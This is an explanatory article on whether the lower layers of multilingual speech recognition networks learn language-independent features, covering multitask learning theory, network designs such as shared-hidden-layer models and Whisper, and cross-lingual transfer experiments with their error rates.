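# Do the lower layers of multilingual neural networks learn language-independent features?

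## The claim and the networks it is about

Automatic speech recognition converts recorded speech into text, and engineers often train a single neural network to do this for many languages. A neural network is a stack of layers, each of which transforms the numbers it receives from the layer below. A common account of multilingual networks is that the lower layers, nearest the audio, learn acoustic features shared by all languages, while the upper layers, nearest the output, specialise in particular ones. This idea is still in everyday use. For example, *Federated Multilingual Speech-LLMs* (2026) describes the 32 layers that process audio in Whisper, OpenAI's multilingual recogniser, as capturing "robust cross-lingual acoustic features".

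Much of the interest in this question is practical. Speech recognisers learn from audio paired with transcripts, and *Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025) points out that most of the world's 7,000 or more languages have so little transcribed audio that no recogniser supports them. *WorldSpeech* (Asonitis, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) counted the hours in the main public collections. Common Voice, the largest crowd-sourced one, covers 134 languages, but only 45 have at least 50 transcribed hours and only 8 have at least 1,000. Transcribing more by hand is slow. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Multilingual Oral History Research* (2026) roughly estimates 508 hours for 12 hours and 42 minutes of interviews, or 40 hours of labour for each hour of tape.

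If the lower layers of an existing network already suit every language, a new language needs only enough transcripts to train the layers above them. In *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text*, Zolkepli (2026) further trained 24 multilingual speech recognisers on 50 low-resource languages, using at most 1,000 clips per language. Networks of the same designs that started from random weights had character error rates, a measure of how many characters are wrong, at least 60 percentage points higher. This shows that earlier training on other languages helps, but it does not by itself show that the benefit comes from the lower layers.

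### From audio to words in a recogniser of about 2013

The claim took its present form in speech recognisers that use two models. The recogniser searches for the word sequence W that maximises p(O | W) × Pr(W), where O is the audio (Microsoft, 2014, lecture slides). The language model supplies Pr(W), the probability of those words in that language. The acoustic model, which contains the layers the claim is about, supplies p(O | W), the likelihood of the audio given those words.

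Acoustic models of this kind work with phones, which are individual speech sounds. The word "it" has two, /ih/ and /t/. A phone sounds different depending on its neighbours, so the model has a separate unit, called a triphone, for each combination of a phone with the one before it and the one after it. The model divides each triphone into a few successive states. Triphone states that sound alike are treated as one unit, called a context-dependent phone state or senone. Each language usually has a few thousand senones.

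The recogniser cuts the audio into short overlapping frames. *The Language-Independent Bottleneck Features* (Veselý, Karafiát and colleagues, 2012) used frames 25 milliseconds long that start every 10 milliseconds. A fixed formula turns each frame into a short list of spectral features, numbers that describe how the sound's energy spreads across frequencies. *Multilingual Training of Deep Neural Networks* (Ghoshal, Swietojanski and Renals, 2013) used 39 numbers per frame and fed the network nine frames at a time, the current one and four on each side, for a total of 351 inputs.

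From there the numbers pass through the hidden layers, which lie between input and output. Each hidden layer computes σ(Wx + b), where x is the output of the layer below, W is a matrix of weights, b is a list of offsets, and σ maps every result into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts W and b. The networks of Ghoshal and his co-authors had seven layers of weights, counting the output layer, and 2,000 units in each hidden layer.

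The output layer is a softmax. It gives every phone state i a score aᵢ, a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs, and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one, using exp(aᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ). Because each score is only a weighted sum, the softmax can distinguish two states only if the hidden layers have already separated them. This is why engineers came to describe the hidden layers as extracting features and the output layer as merely classifying. The recogniser then divides each probability by how common the state is, and combines the results over time with the language model to find the best word sequence. Before training, an existing recogniser aligns each transcript with its audio, so that every frame has a correct state. Training then adjusts all the weights to make those states more probable.

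The usual score for the finished system is the word error rate (WER), which is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. A lower WER is better. Papers often report relative changes, so a fall from 20% to 19% counts as a 5% reduction.

### Three kinds of network

In a shared-hidden-layer network, speech in every language passes through the same hidden layers, but each language has its own output layer because its phone states are different. During training, a frame of German speech passes through the shared layers to the German softmax, and the resulting error changes the German output weights and the shared layers but not the other output layers. In the lecture slides *Multilingual Speech Recognition*, Renals (2018) justifies the claim by reasoning that the hidden layers must learn features relevant to all the languages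 because the languages share those layers.

A self-supervised speech model trains on audio without transcripts. In wav2vec 2.0, the method that Keren and colleagues adopted, a few convolutional layers first turn the recording into one vector every 20 milliseconds. Training blanks out stretches of these vectors and passes the rest to a Transformer, a stack of layers in which the representation of each moment can draw on every other moment. The network learns to make the Transformer's output c at a blanked moment more similar to q, a discretised version of the missing vector, than to 100 distractors from elsewhere in the same recording. The loss is −log [exp(sim(c, q)) / Σ exp(sim(c, q′))], where sim is cosine similarity and the sum runs over q and the distractors. The objective uses neither phones nor language labels, so one network can train on many languages. XLS-R trained on 128, and the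 models of Keren and colleagues, which have between 24 and 128 Transformer layers, trained on more than 1,600. To get a recogniser, engineers add an output layer and continue training on transcribed speech.

An encoder-decoder speech model has an encoder that turns a recording into a sequence of vectors and a decoder that produces the transcript piece by piece, using the output of the encoder's last layer. Whisper is the best-known example. It uses the same weights for all 99 of its listed languages. A marker at the start of the transcript identifies the language, and the output vocabulary can represent any script.

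These differences affect what the claim means. In a shared-hidden-layer network, the engineer decides before training which layers belong to one language. Whisper has no layers assigned to one language, so any specialisation has to arise in training. The meaning of "lower" also depends on whether one counts the encoder alone or the whole model. Layer 20 of a 32-layer encoder is an upper layer of the encoder but a lower layer of the whole model, so a finding about "lower layers" means little without the layer's number and the total number of layers.

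### From universal phone sets to shared hidden layers

Early multilingual speech recognisers shared sounds across languages, whereas later ones shared network layers. Fér, Matějka and colleagues (2017), in *Multilingually trained bottleneck features in spoken language recognition*, trace the earlier approach to Tanja Schultz and Alex Waibel, who in 2001 used the International Phonetic Alphabet to merge the phones of different languages into one set. Other researchers modelled attributes that occur in all languages, such as voicing and nasality, or mapped the phones of one language onto those of another. To merge or map phones, researchers must first decide which sounds in different languages count as the same. That decision can be wrong, because the same phonetic symbol may stand for audibly different sounds in two languages.

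Scanzio, Laface and colleagues (2008) avoided that decision in *On the Use of a Multilingual Neural Network Front-End*. A 2005 network had defined common phones wherever languages had similar sounds. Scanzio and his colleagues instead kept the phones of their ten languages separate (counting British and American English as two) and gave each language its own softmax, ranging from 451 outputs for Spanish to 950 for German. All ten languages shared the two hidden layers below, which had 600 and 500 units. The paper describes the output of the second hidden layer as "language independent discriminative features".

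The multilingual network did slightly worse on native speakers than networks trained on one language each, but slightly better on non-native speakers. The researchers also froze the two hidden layers (held their weights fixed) and trained only a new output layer for Polish, which none of the ten corpora contained. With less than 10 hours of Polish, this network did better than one trained on Polish from scratch, but with all 20.8 hours it did slightly worse, getting 78.5% of words correct against 79.5%.

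The papers of 2012 and 2013 made this design deeper and introduced the terms used to describe it. Veselý and colleagues explained why separate output layers should work better than the alternatives. If one softmax covers every phone of every language, the network wastes capacity on telling near-identical German and Czech sounds apart. If a phonetician merges similar phones, the network has to treat sounds that differ as one class. Ghoshal and colleagues called the hidden layers "feature extractors" and hypothesised that they would transfer between languages. Huang, Li and colleagues, in *Cross-language Knowledge Transfer using Multilingual Deep Neural Network with Shared Hidden Layers*, argued that the final classifier should differ between languages but that the feature transformations beneath it could be shared. At Google, Heigold, Vanhoucke and colleagues, in *Multilingual Acoustic Models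 Using Distributed Deep Neural Networks*, applied the approach to 10,000 hours of speech. All four groups reported lower error rates than single-language networks for most or all of their languages.

Veselý and colleagues drew the strongest conclusion, that the structure of the network concentrates all language-dependent information in the output layer, so the rest "produces language independent features". This does not follow from the structure, because training can still reserve hidden units for one language even though the structure reserves none. A layer of 2,000 units could devote 500 to each of four languages, with nothing in common between them, and still count as shared. In *A Survey of Multilingual Models for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Yadav and Sitaram (2022) report a serious hypothesis that a recogniser for nine Indian languages does this in a milder form, keeping different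 parts of the network for different languages alongside features common to all.

### Four readings of "language-independent"

The term covers at least four different properties, and an experiment that bears on one may have no bearing on the others.

| Reading | What it asserts about the lower layers | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Shareable | One set of weights can serve several languages without loss of accuracy. | Giving each language its own lower layers, with the same data, lowers the error rate. |
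| Transferable | Features learned on some languages help with a language absent from training. | Layers from a donor network (one trained earlier on other languages) do no better on the new language than layers trained on it from scratch. |
| Language-invariant | Nobody can tell from the features which language a person is speaking. | A probe, meaning a small classifier trained on one layer's output, names the language well above chance. |
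| Independent of training language | Much the same features arise whichever language the network trained on. | Networks trained on different languages represent the same speech differently in their lower layers. |

Authors use "language-independent" to mean either transferable to new languages or invariant across languages, and they switch between the two without saying so. *Sequence-based Multi-lingual Low Resource Speech Recognition* (2018) uses the transferable sense when it credits multilingual networks with a "portable, language independent representation", since its evidence is a donor network given a new softmax for Kurmanji, a language the network had not been trained on. The warning in *Deep Transfer Learning for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2023), a survey, that shared hidden layers may still hold language-dependent features is about invariance.

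Being shareable is the weakest of the four. Spectral features are already shareable, because the same formula computes them for every language, and the output of a lower layer that passed them on almost unchanged would be shareable too. The claim is interesting only if the lower layers transform the features in a useful way.

In practice, too, a network can fit one reading of the claim but not another. *Adversarial Training for Multilingual Acoustic Modeling* (Hu, Sak and Liao, 2019) reports that one network trained on seven languages had an average WER of 40.3%, compared with 42.9% for single-language networks, although French got worse. Yet a simple linear classifier could identify the language of 62.2% of frames from the shared layers alone, where guessing among seven equally common languages would be right 14% of the time. Training the shared layers to make the language harder to identify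 lowered the figure to 48.8%, still far above chance. Hu, Sak and Liao attribute the remainder to phonetic information, which itself helps to identify a language. This seems right, and it makes invariance a very demanding standard, because languages differ in which sounds they use and how often, so even the output of a perfect detector of universal speech sounds would contain some information about the language.

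Early evidence is mixed on whether the features in lower layers are independent of the training language. *A layer-wise analysis of Mandarin and English suprasegmentals in SSL speech models* (2024) compared wav2vec 2.0 models of the two languages on features such as stress, and found similar performance at layer 0, the input to the Transformer. However, *Lost but not erased* (2026) examined models that had switched language during training, for instance from German to French, and found that traces of the first language's family survived most strongly in the early layers, where we would least expect them if the claim is right.

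### Specialisation in the upper layers

The claim also says that upper layers specialise in particular languages. Either half of the claim could be true without the other. A network might have general features in every layer, or it might separate languages near the input and bring them together in later layers.

The 2013 networks were designed with some language specialisation. Heigold and colleagues shared the bottom three of four hidden layers across languages and gave each language its own top hidden layer and output layer. They chose this division because, when they adapted an English network to Portuguese, retraining only those two layers was a good compromise between accuracy, training time and the risk of overfitting. Since the design separated the upper layers by language, the differences between them are not a discovery.

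Models without language-specific layers offer a better test, and the first results do not all favour the claim. In the comparison of Mandarin and English models, training on the language under test gave an advantage only within the Transformer, above layer 0, as the claim would predict. But *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (2025) found that the acoustic features of different languages in Whisper's encoder grow more alike from layer to layer, through to the last. Both findings can be correct, because the first comes from separate networks that each trained on a single language, while Whisper handles many languages in one network. Its training favours similar features across languages, since a single decoder has to use the encoder's output for all of them.

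## What theory predicts when languages share layers

Training a network with shared hidden layers minimises one total error, to which every language contributes. The form of that total and a small body of theory about it show when sharing should help, and that a shared layer can still hold information about the language.

### One loss, separate output layers

Let f(x) be the list of features that the last shared layer computes from a stretch of audio x. Let θ stand for all the weights that produce those features, and Vₖ for the output weights of language k. The network's probabilities for the phone states of language k are then pₖ = softmax(Vₖ f(x)). With n languages and mₖ labelled frames in language k, training minimises

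L = Σₖ (1/mₖ) Σⱼ −log pₖ(yₖⱼ | xₖⱼ),

where j runs over the frames of language k and yₖⱼ is the correct state for frame j. Wang, Zhang and Vinayak (2025), in *Bridging Lifelong and Multi-Task Representation Learning via Algorithm and Complexity Measure*, give the general form of this procedure. It looks for the one feature function and the n output layers that together have the lowest average error on the training data.

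Each Vₖ appears in only one term of the outer sum, so its gradient depends only on the frames of language k. The shared weights θ appear in every term, so their gradient is a sum over languages, ∂L/∂θ = Σₖ ∂Lₖ/∂θ, where Lₖ is the term for language k. For a given weight, the gradients from two languages add up if they have the same sign and cancel if they have opposite signs. When they cancel, the layer has to use weights that are a compromise between the languages or use different units for different languages.

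For a single frame, let e be the vector of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted at the correct state. The gradient with respect to the features is Vₖᵀe. Language k therefore influences a feature only through its own output weights on that feature, and has no influence if those weights are zero.

The factor 1/mₖ gives every language equal weight. Without it, every frame would count equally, and the languages with the most data would dominate the sum. Heigold and colleagues' training sets ranged from 80 hours for Basque to 1,490 hours for European Spanish, so Spanish would contribute almost 19 times as many terms as Basque.

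### Why sharing should help

In *Multitask Learning*, Caruana (1997) described four ways summed gradients can improve a shared layer. He worked with small networks on problems such as steering a vehicle from road images, but the mechanisms also apply to speech. For example, two languages might both need voicing, the vibration of the vocal folds that distinguishes "z" from "s".

- **Data amplification.** The labels of both languages contain errors. If the errors are independent, they partly average out in the summed gradient, and the network learns voicing more accurately than from either language alone.
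- **Attribute selection.** Only some of the several hundred input numbers carry information about voicing. A clearer training signal makes it easier to tell which. An earlier paper by Caruana, *Learning Many Related Tasks at the Same Time with Backpropagation*, detects this by checking whether connections to the relevant inputs grow faster than the others.
- **Eavesdropping.** Voicing may be easy to learn from one language and hard to learn from another, where it matters only in combination with other cues. Once the first language has produced the feature, the second can use it.
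- **Representation bias.** Training from random weights can end in several different solutions. Caruana built two tasks, one of which could settle equally well in solution A or B and the other in A or C. Networks trained on both usually settled in A, the solution that suits both tasks.

Representation bias can also lead tasks to different solutions. When Caruana biased the first task strongly toward B, the second usually ended in C, even though it was equally likely to end in A or C when trained alone. The networks were large enough to hold separate solutions, and joint training moved the second task away from A, the solution the first task was biased away from.

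Joint training might help even when the tasks have no features in common, because the extra tasks can add noise, which sometimes keeps a network from overfitting. Caruana tested this by shuffling the labels of the extra tasks among the training examples, so that they were unrelated to the inputs. On the steering task, eight extra tasks had cut the error by about 16% compared with the best single-task network. After shuffling, the multitask networks did about as well as single-task ones, so in his problems the benefit came from the information in the extra labels. A lower word error rate in a multilingual recogniser needs a similar control before it counts as evidence of common features.

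Caruana also trained one network with 64 hidden units on 120 artificial functions and worked out which units each output relied on. The more variables functions had in common, the more units they shared, and functions with no common variables tended to rely on different units. If languages behave the same way, a shared layer will contain some common features and some that serve only a few languages, in proportions that depend on how similar the languages are.

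Heigold and colleagues used their speech results to infer which mechanisms were at work. Reusing a trained network's layers can pass on its representation bias and limit overfitting, but the other three mechanisms need joint training. For European Portuguese, with 100 hours of speech, the word error rate was 21.8% from scratch, 20.9% starting from an English network, and 20.5% with joint training on eleven languages and dialects. They concluded from the further drop with joint training that at least one of those three mechanisms contributed. That is plausible, but the joint network was trained on about 10,000 hours of speech, against 3,000 for the English one, so the extra data might also explain the drop.

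### How many examples sharing saves

Baxter (1995), in *Learning Internal Representations*, proved that the number of examples needed per task is at most of the order of

m = a + b/n,

where n is the number of tasks, a is the cost of learning one output layer once the features are known, and b is the cost of learning the features. The reason is roughly a matter of counting. Together the tasks have na + b unknowns to determine and nm examples to determine them with. As n grows, the cost per task falls towards a, as if someone had supplied the features in advance. *Multi-Task Learning of Conditional Mean Operators* (2026) derives the same relation in terms of error. With a fixed number of examples per task, sharing features across K tasks divides the largest part of the error bound by √K.

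Baxter's *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (2000) works out the quantities *a* and *b* for neural networks. For a task with a single output, *a* is proportional to the number of features, and *b* is proportional to the number of weights that compute them. Baxter expected *b* to be much larger than *a* in speech recognition.

In the networks of Ghoshal and colleagues, the difference is smaller than this suggests. The six hidden layers have about 20.7 million weights. An output layer for 3,000 phone states, a typical number, adds another 6 million, because every state needs a weight for each of the 2,000 features. If we use the number of weights as a stand-in for the number of examples needed, the examples needed per language fall from 26.7 million for one language to about 9 million for seven, and can never fall below 6 million. The bound has unknown constants, so only the ratio is meaningful,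 but a reduction of two thirds is still large.

The result depends on several assumptions, and multilingual speech meets only some of them.

- **Good common features exist.** The theorem limits the gap between training error and error on new examples. If no single set of features suits all the languages, both errors can be high.
- **Tasks have equal amounts of data.** Baxter assumed this mainly to simplify the analysis. Real speech collections are far from equal.
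- **The size of the feature layers stays fixed.** Caruana usually found that the shared layer had to grow as he added tasks. If b grows in proportion to n, then b/n stays constant and the saving disappears.
- **Training finds a good solution.** The theorem covers whatever weights training arrives at, but it does not guarantee that training will reach a low error. Caruana noted that joint training often hurts if it stops at the wrong time.

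Even when all these conditions hold, the bound applies to the average over tasks. Results for one language can get worse while the average improves, as they did for French in the seven-language network of Hu, Sak and Liao.

The theory so far concerns the shareable reading, whether one set of weights can serve the languages in training. For the transferable reading, Baxter also had to assume that the training tasks and the new task are random draws from the same population. Researchers instead choose languages for their data or their family, and all but one of the languages Heigold and colleagues used were Romance. Baxter's guarantee also requires on the order of b training tasks. If each language counts as a task, the network above would need millions of languages, far more than exist.

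Baxter suspected that this requirement was much too strict. In one experiment, features trained on 400 Japanese characters were good enough to classify some 2,600 others, although the feature layers had several hundred thousand weights. The theory therefore allows features trained on few languages to transfer to new ones, but does not guarantee that they will.

Later work replaces the assumption that tasks are sampled at random with a condition on the tasks themselves. Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, showed that if the training tasks are diverse enough, learning a new task takes only as much data as learning its output layer. Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Guarantees for Nonlinear Representation Learning*, explained what diversity requires when the output layers are linear. With one output per task, the new task's output weights must be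 a linear combination of the training tasks' output weights. The training inputs must also cover the kinds of input that occur in the new task.

### A shared layer that identifies the language

A small example shows how these conditions work and why a shared layer need not be language-invariant. Suppose the last shared layer of a two-language network outputs three numbers: voicing, which distinguishes words in language A; pitch, which distinguishes words in language B; and an offset caused by the microphones used to record B.

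| Feature | In speech from A | In speech from B | Weight in A's output layer | Weight in B's output layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voicing | varies | varies | 4 | 0 |
| Pitch | varies | varies | 0 | 4 |
| Recording offset | always 0 | always 1 | 0 | 0 |

Both languages can reach full accuracy with this layer, so it is shareable. A probe that checks whether the third number is above one half identifies the language every time, so the layer is not language-invariant. Both output layers give the offset a weight of zero, so the gradient Vₖᵀe is zero for that feature in either language, and training does not push the layer to remove the offset. Removing it would take an extra term in the loss, such as a penalty when a classifier can identify the language.

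Whether the layer transfers depends on the new language. One that uses voicing needs only a new output layer with the weights (4, 0, 0). A language that uses voicing and pitch together is just as easy, even though neither A nor B combines them, because its weights are a combination of theirs. But the new language might distinguish two sounds only by aspiration, the puff of air after the "p" in "pin". Neither A nor B needs aspiration, so the network could drop it without increasing training error. The two sounds would then produce the same three numbers, and no output layer could do better than chance. In *Cross-lingual adaptation with multi-task adaptive networks*, Bell, Driesen and Renals (2014) gave this as a reason to include the target language in training from the start, since the network then keeps distinctions that the other languages lack.

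The example also shows how the fourth reading, independence from the training language, differs from the first. A single layer can serve both languages, but a network trained only on A could drop pitch and one trained only on B could drop voicing, so the two networks' features could have nothing in common.

Information about the language can even be useful. Suppose the network has room for only one feature above these three. It could compute v(1 − r) + pr, where v is voicing, p is pitch and r is the offset. This equals voicing in A and pitch in B. Both output layers would then rely on the same unit, but it would respond to a different property of the sound in each language. So even if several languages rely heavily on a unit, it may not detect anything common to them.

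Differences like the offset occur in real collections. In Heigold and colleagues' data, the Catalan, Basque, European Portuguese and Romanian recordings were read speech, and the rest were spontaneous. A probe on such a network could identify languages better than chance from the style of speech alone.

### The argument for depth

The arguments so far don't imply that lower layers should be more general than upper ones. Every shared layer receives gradients summed over languages, and Baxter's theorem divides the network only once, between the features and the output layers. The claim about lower layers needs a separate argument, which starts from what the languages have in common at the network's input and output.

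Languages have much in common at the input. Their speakers have the same kind of vocal tract, and the recogniser converts every recording into the same spectral features. Detecting a burst of noise or a resonance of the mouth should be useful in any language. The phone states at the output, however, differ between languages. Huang and colleagues describe the hidden layers as computing increasingly complex features, and the last of them must separate each language's states for the softmax. The pressure to specialise should therefore be strongest near the output.

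If lower layers learn language-independent features, giving each language its own upper layers should reduce accuracy only slightly or even improve it, while giving each its own lower layers should waste data. Lower layers should also transfer to new languages better than upper layers do, and be more similar across networks trained on different languages.

The argument is plausible but not conclusive. It shows that general features would be useful in the lower layers, but training may still produce other features. It also assumes that languages differ mainly in how they label sounds, but even phones with the same label can sound different across languages. Some of these differences are simple acoustic ones that even a lower layer could detect.

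The prediction can reverse if the inputs themselves differ between languages, for example if one language comes from telephone calls and another from studio recordings. This difference is present from the first layer, so the lower layers are the natural place to correct for it. The upper layers could stay the same if the corrected features mean the same thing in both languages. *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* (2022) found this pattern in image recognition. When the new images were corrupted versions of the kind used in training, retraining only the earlier layers could work better than retraining the later layers or the whole network.

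Where such differences are large, the lower layers should contain more information about the language, and common features should appear in higher layers. Zhang and colleagues describe the limiting case, in which the inputs of the training tasks and the new task do not overlap. In general, success on the training tasks is then no evidence of success on the new one, even if the correct output weights are identical. Text in different scripts comes close to this case because the languages share few input symbols.

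## Reusing hidden layers for a new language

Theory does not settle whether features learned on some languages will help with another. The direct test is to reuse a trained network's hidden layers for a language it was not trained on and count the errors. Most of the evidence cited for language-independent features comes from tests of this kind, which bear on the claim when "language-independent" is taken to mean "transferable".

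### How the test works

The experiment has five steps.

1. Train a donor network on one or more source languages.
2. Discard its output layers.
3. Attach a new output layer with random weights and one unit for each phone state of the new language.
4. Train on transcribed speech in the new language, changing either the output layer alone (with the hidden layers frozen) or the whole network.
5. Compare the word error rate with that of a network trained from random weights on the same speech.

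Freezing the hidden layers makes the test stricter, because the network can then do well only if the donor's last hidden layer already separates the phone states of the new language. If the whole network is retrained, the donor provides only the starting weights, and the final features may be quite different from those the donor learned.

Grézl and Karafiát point out in *Adapting Multilingual Neural Network Hierarchy to a New Language* (2014) that retraining everything can also spoil good hidden layers, because the random weights of the new output layer produce large errors at first, and these can spread downwards. They therefore trained the output layer alone for five to seven passes through the data, then unfroze the other layers and trained for six more passes at a tenth of the learning rate.

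### English and Mandarin on borrowed layers

Huang and colleagues ran the best-known version of the test. They trained a network with hidden layers shared across French, German, Spanish and Italian, then reused those layers for English. The table gives word error rates (%) for three amounts of transcribed English.

| Hours of English | From scratch | Donor layers frozen | Donor layers retrained |
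|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 38.9 | 28.0 | 33.4 |
| 9 | 30.9 | 25.3 | 28.9 |
| 36 | 23.0 | 22.4 | 21.6 |

The frozen layers lowered the WER by 10.9 percentage points with 3 hours of English, 5.6 points with 9 hours, and only 0.6 points with 36 hours. As we would expect from Baxter's analysis, reused layers help less once there is enough speech in the new language to learn the features from scratch.

Freezing the hidden layers beat retraining them by 5.4 points with 3 hours of English speech and by 3.6 points with 9 hours. A network with so many weights easily overfits a few hours of speech, and the random output layer may also have caused the damage that Grézl and Karafiát describe. With 36 hours, retraining was better by 0.8 points. The borrowed features were therefore good for English, but training on enough English speech could still improve them.

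Much of the gain did not require multilingual training. Huang and colleagues also reused the hidden layers of a network trained only on French. With those layers frozen and 9 hours of English training data, the WER was 27.3%. This was 3.6 points better than training from scratch, nearly two thirds of the improvement from the four-language layers. Training on French alone does not discourage features peculiar to French, so this part of the gain shows only that features learned for one language can be useful in another. At most the remaining 2.0 points are due to learning from several languages, and some of that difference may be due to the four-language network having trained on more speech.

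English is related to all four source languages, so Huang and colleagues also tested a more distant language, Mandarin. Transfer lowered the Mandarin character error rate from 45.1% to 35.6% with 3 hours of training data, from 40.3% to 33.9% with 9 hours, from 31.7% to 28.4% with 36 hours, and from 29.0% to 26.6% with 139 hours. A recogniser trained on 36 hours with the transferred layers was slightly better than one trained on 139 hours without them. The relative gains at 3 and 9 hours (21% and 16%) were a little smaller than the best gains for English (28% and 18%), but at 36 hours Mandarin gained more. Much of what the layers learned from four European languages was evidently useful for a tonal language from another family.

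The transferred layers helped mainly because of what the network had learned by telling phones apart, not because of exposure to a large amount of speech. As a control, Huang and colleagues trained hidden layers on multilingual speech without using the transcripts. With these layers frozen, training on 9 hours of English gave a WER of 38.7%, 7.8 points worse than training from scratch. Retraining all the layers lowered the WER to 30.2%, only 0.7 points better than training from scratch.

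That conclusion holds for the unsupervised methods of 2013, but self-supervised training makes far better use of untranscribed audio. When Keren and colleagues retrained a self-supervised model on 9.1 hours of Upper Sorbian, a Slavic language of eastern Germany, it got 2.2% of characters wrong.

### More languages or more speech

A donor network trained on more languages has usually also trained on more hours of speech, and few experiments separate the two. Ghoshal and colleagues trained a single network on one language after another. They began with Czech, replaced the Czech output layer with a German one, retrained the whole network, and repeated the process for French, Spanish, Portuguese, Russian and Polish. They had initialised the hidden layers with unsupervised training on Polish, but the choice of language for this step had made little difference in the group's earlier work. The last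 two columns give word error rates in per cent.

| Language | Hours of its own speech | Trained on this language alone | Trained after the languages above it and Czech |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 14.9 | 11.2 | 9.4 |
| French | 22.8 | 22.6 | 22.6 |
| Spanish | 17.6 | 22.3 | 21.2 |
| Portuguese | 22.8 | 19.1 | 18.9 |
| Russian | 19.8 | 27.5 | 26.3 |
| Polish | 19.4 | 17.4 | 15.9 |

German gained 1.8 points and Polish 1.5, while French gained nothing. Ghoshal and colleagues warn that they did not control for the amount of data, which seems to matter. French and Portuguese had the most speech of their own and gained the least, while German had the least speech and gained the most. Six languages are too few to be conclusive, especially as each had a different donor, but the pattern is consistent with the earlier languages mainly making up for a shortage of data.

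Extra data did not always help, though. Training on Czech first left the WER for Russian at 27.5%, the same as without Czech, even though both are Slavic languages. It fell to 26.6% only when training on German, French and Spanish came between Czech and Russian. For Polish, adding Portuguese to the sequence made the result worse. Ghoshal and colleagues suspected that training on one language after another was a poor method, or that differences between the recordings needed better correction.

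Veselý and colleagues avoided the first problem by training on all the source languages at once (Czech, English, German, Portuguese and Spanish), and they did not retrain the network for the new language. The second of the network's three hidden layers was a bottleneck of 30 units, so all information reaching the output layers had to pass through 30 numbers per frame. These numbers, called bottleneck features, replaced the spectral features in a conventional recogniser that had no neural network of its own and was trained only on the new language. The table compares word error rates in per cent for different features.

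| New language | Spectral features | Best single-language donor | Five-language donor | Network trained on the new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 33.5 | 33.7 (Czech) | 32.3 | 32.5 |
| Turkish | 32.0 | 32.0 (Czech) | 30.7 | 30.4 |
| Vietnamese | 27.3 | 28.1 (Spanish) | 26.8 | 23.4 |

The five-language donor improved on the spectral features for all three languages, while no single-language donor improved on them for any. For Russian, the five-language donor did slightly better than a network trained on Russian. This is stronger evidence for multilingual training than Huang's comparison, because here the features from one foreign language brought no benefit. But the five languages together had 82 hours of speech, about three times as much as Czech, which had the most of the five, so the extra hours may explain some of the difference.

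These features have limits. On Vietnamese, the five-language donor did 3.4 points worse than a network trained on Vietnamese. Veselý and colleagues point out that Vietnamese is tonal and very different from the five source languages, which are all Indo-European. A bottleneck of 30 numbers leaves little room for distinctions that the source languages do not use, as in the earlier example of aspiration.

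A later experiment by Ram, Miculicich and Bourlard (2019), in *Multilingual Bottleneck Features for Query by Example Spoken Term Detection*, comes close to holding the speech constant. They trained a separate network on each of five languages (Portuguese, Spanish, Russian, French and German), with about 20 hours of speech per language, and joined the networks' bottleneck features into one list. They compared this list with the features of a single shared-hidden-layer network trained on the same five languages. The task was to find a spoken query in recordings of other languages, such as Albanian and Basque, without any training on them.

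For exact matches, the error measure (a normalised cross entropy, where lower is better) was 0.558 for the best single-language features, 0.546 for the joined list and 0.461 for the shared network. The joined list and the shared network used the same speech, so extra hours alone do not explain the difference between them. This suggests that sharing the layers improved the features, but the control is only partial because the shared network had two more hidden layers than the separate ones, and the joined list gave poor features the same weight as good ones.

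Grézl and Karafiát's results on Assamese, Bengali, Haitian Creole, Lao and Zulu allow a rough comparison between bottleneck features learned from foreign speech and those learned from the new language. Before any adaptation, features learned from 186 hours of Cantonese, Pashto and Turkish did about as well as features learned from about 8 hours of the new language. Adding Tagalog and Vietnamese, which brought the total to 304 hours, made the foreign-language features 1.0 to 2.9 points better than those learned from the 8 hours. They were still 3.7 to 7.7 points worse than features learned from the full 57 to 74 hours in the new language.

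If the features were fully independent of language, training on 304 hours of any mixture of languages should work at least as well as training on 74 hours of the target language. All the recordings came from the Babel research programme, which collected mostly telephone speech, so differences in recording methods are unlikely to explain the whole gap. The features transfer to new languages, but they are better suited to the languages they were learned from.

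### Which languages make good donors

Comparing donor networks trained on different languages also tests whether the features are general. If they are fully general, the choice of languages should not matter, as long as each donor was trained on enough good speech.

In *Sequence-based Multi-lingual Low Resource Speech Recognition*, Siddharth Dalmia and his co-authors tested this with a recurrent network, whose layers also pass information forwards and backwards in time. They froze its six hidden layers and trained only a new softmax for Kurmanji, a Kurdish language. A donor trained on 79 hours of Turkish did better than one trained on 300 hours of English. When they extended a four-language donor, adding four more languages helped Kurmanji more than adding the 300 hours of English. They concluded that using related languages and more languages matters more than the hours of training data.

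Two details complicate this conclusion. Turkish and Kurmanji belong to different language families, so "related" here means having many phones in common. But the four extra languages included Pashto, which belongs to the same Iranian branch as Kurmanji, so adding languages may have helped partly because one of them was a relative of Kurmanji. Also, Turkish, Kurmanji and the four extra languages all came from the Babel collection, while the English data came from elsewhere, so similar recordings could have produced the same ranking.

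The donor networks ranked differently on the languages they had trained on than on Kurmanji. For Kazakh, one of the original four languages, the single-language network had a WER of 55.9%. The four-language network lowered it to 53.2%, and adding English lowered it to 52.3%, but adding the four extra languages raised it to 57.5%. So the network whose layers transferred best to Kurmanji did worse on Kazakh than a network trained on Kazakh alone.

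In Veselý and colleagues' comparison of features from networks trained on a single language, the amount of training speech seems to matter more than how closely the languages are related. Czech had 26.8 hours of speech, while the other languages had between 12 and 17. It was the best foreign source of features for five of the seven other languages, including English and Turkish. Even Portuguese did better with features from Czech than with those from Spanish, a much closer relative.

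The donor also matters less when the whole network is retrained. In the experiments with Kurmanji and Swahili, retraining the whole network outperformed training only the softmax layer once 2 to 4 hours of the new language were available. With that much data, Dalmia and his co-authors found very little difference between donors.

Researchers have recently revisited this question with models already trained on dozens or even thousands of languages. In *Evaluating the Effect of Linguistic Relatedness on Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Florian, Amol and colleagues (2026) retrained four such models first on a donor language and then on the new one. For Kalenjin, a Nilotic language of Kenya, the donors were two related languages (Dholuo and Maasai) and two unrelated ones (Kikuyu and Somali). With one hour of Kalenjin, the small version of Whisper had a word error rate of 81.1% without a donor and between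 80.3% and 81.5% with one, depending on the donor.

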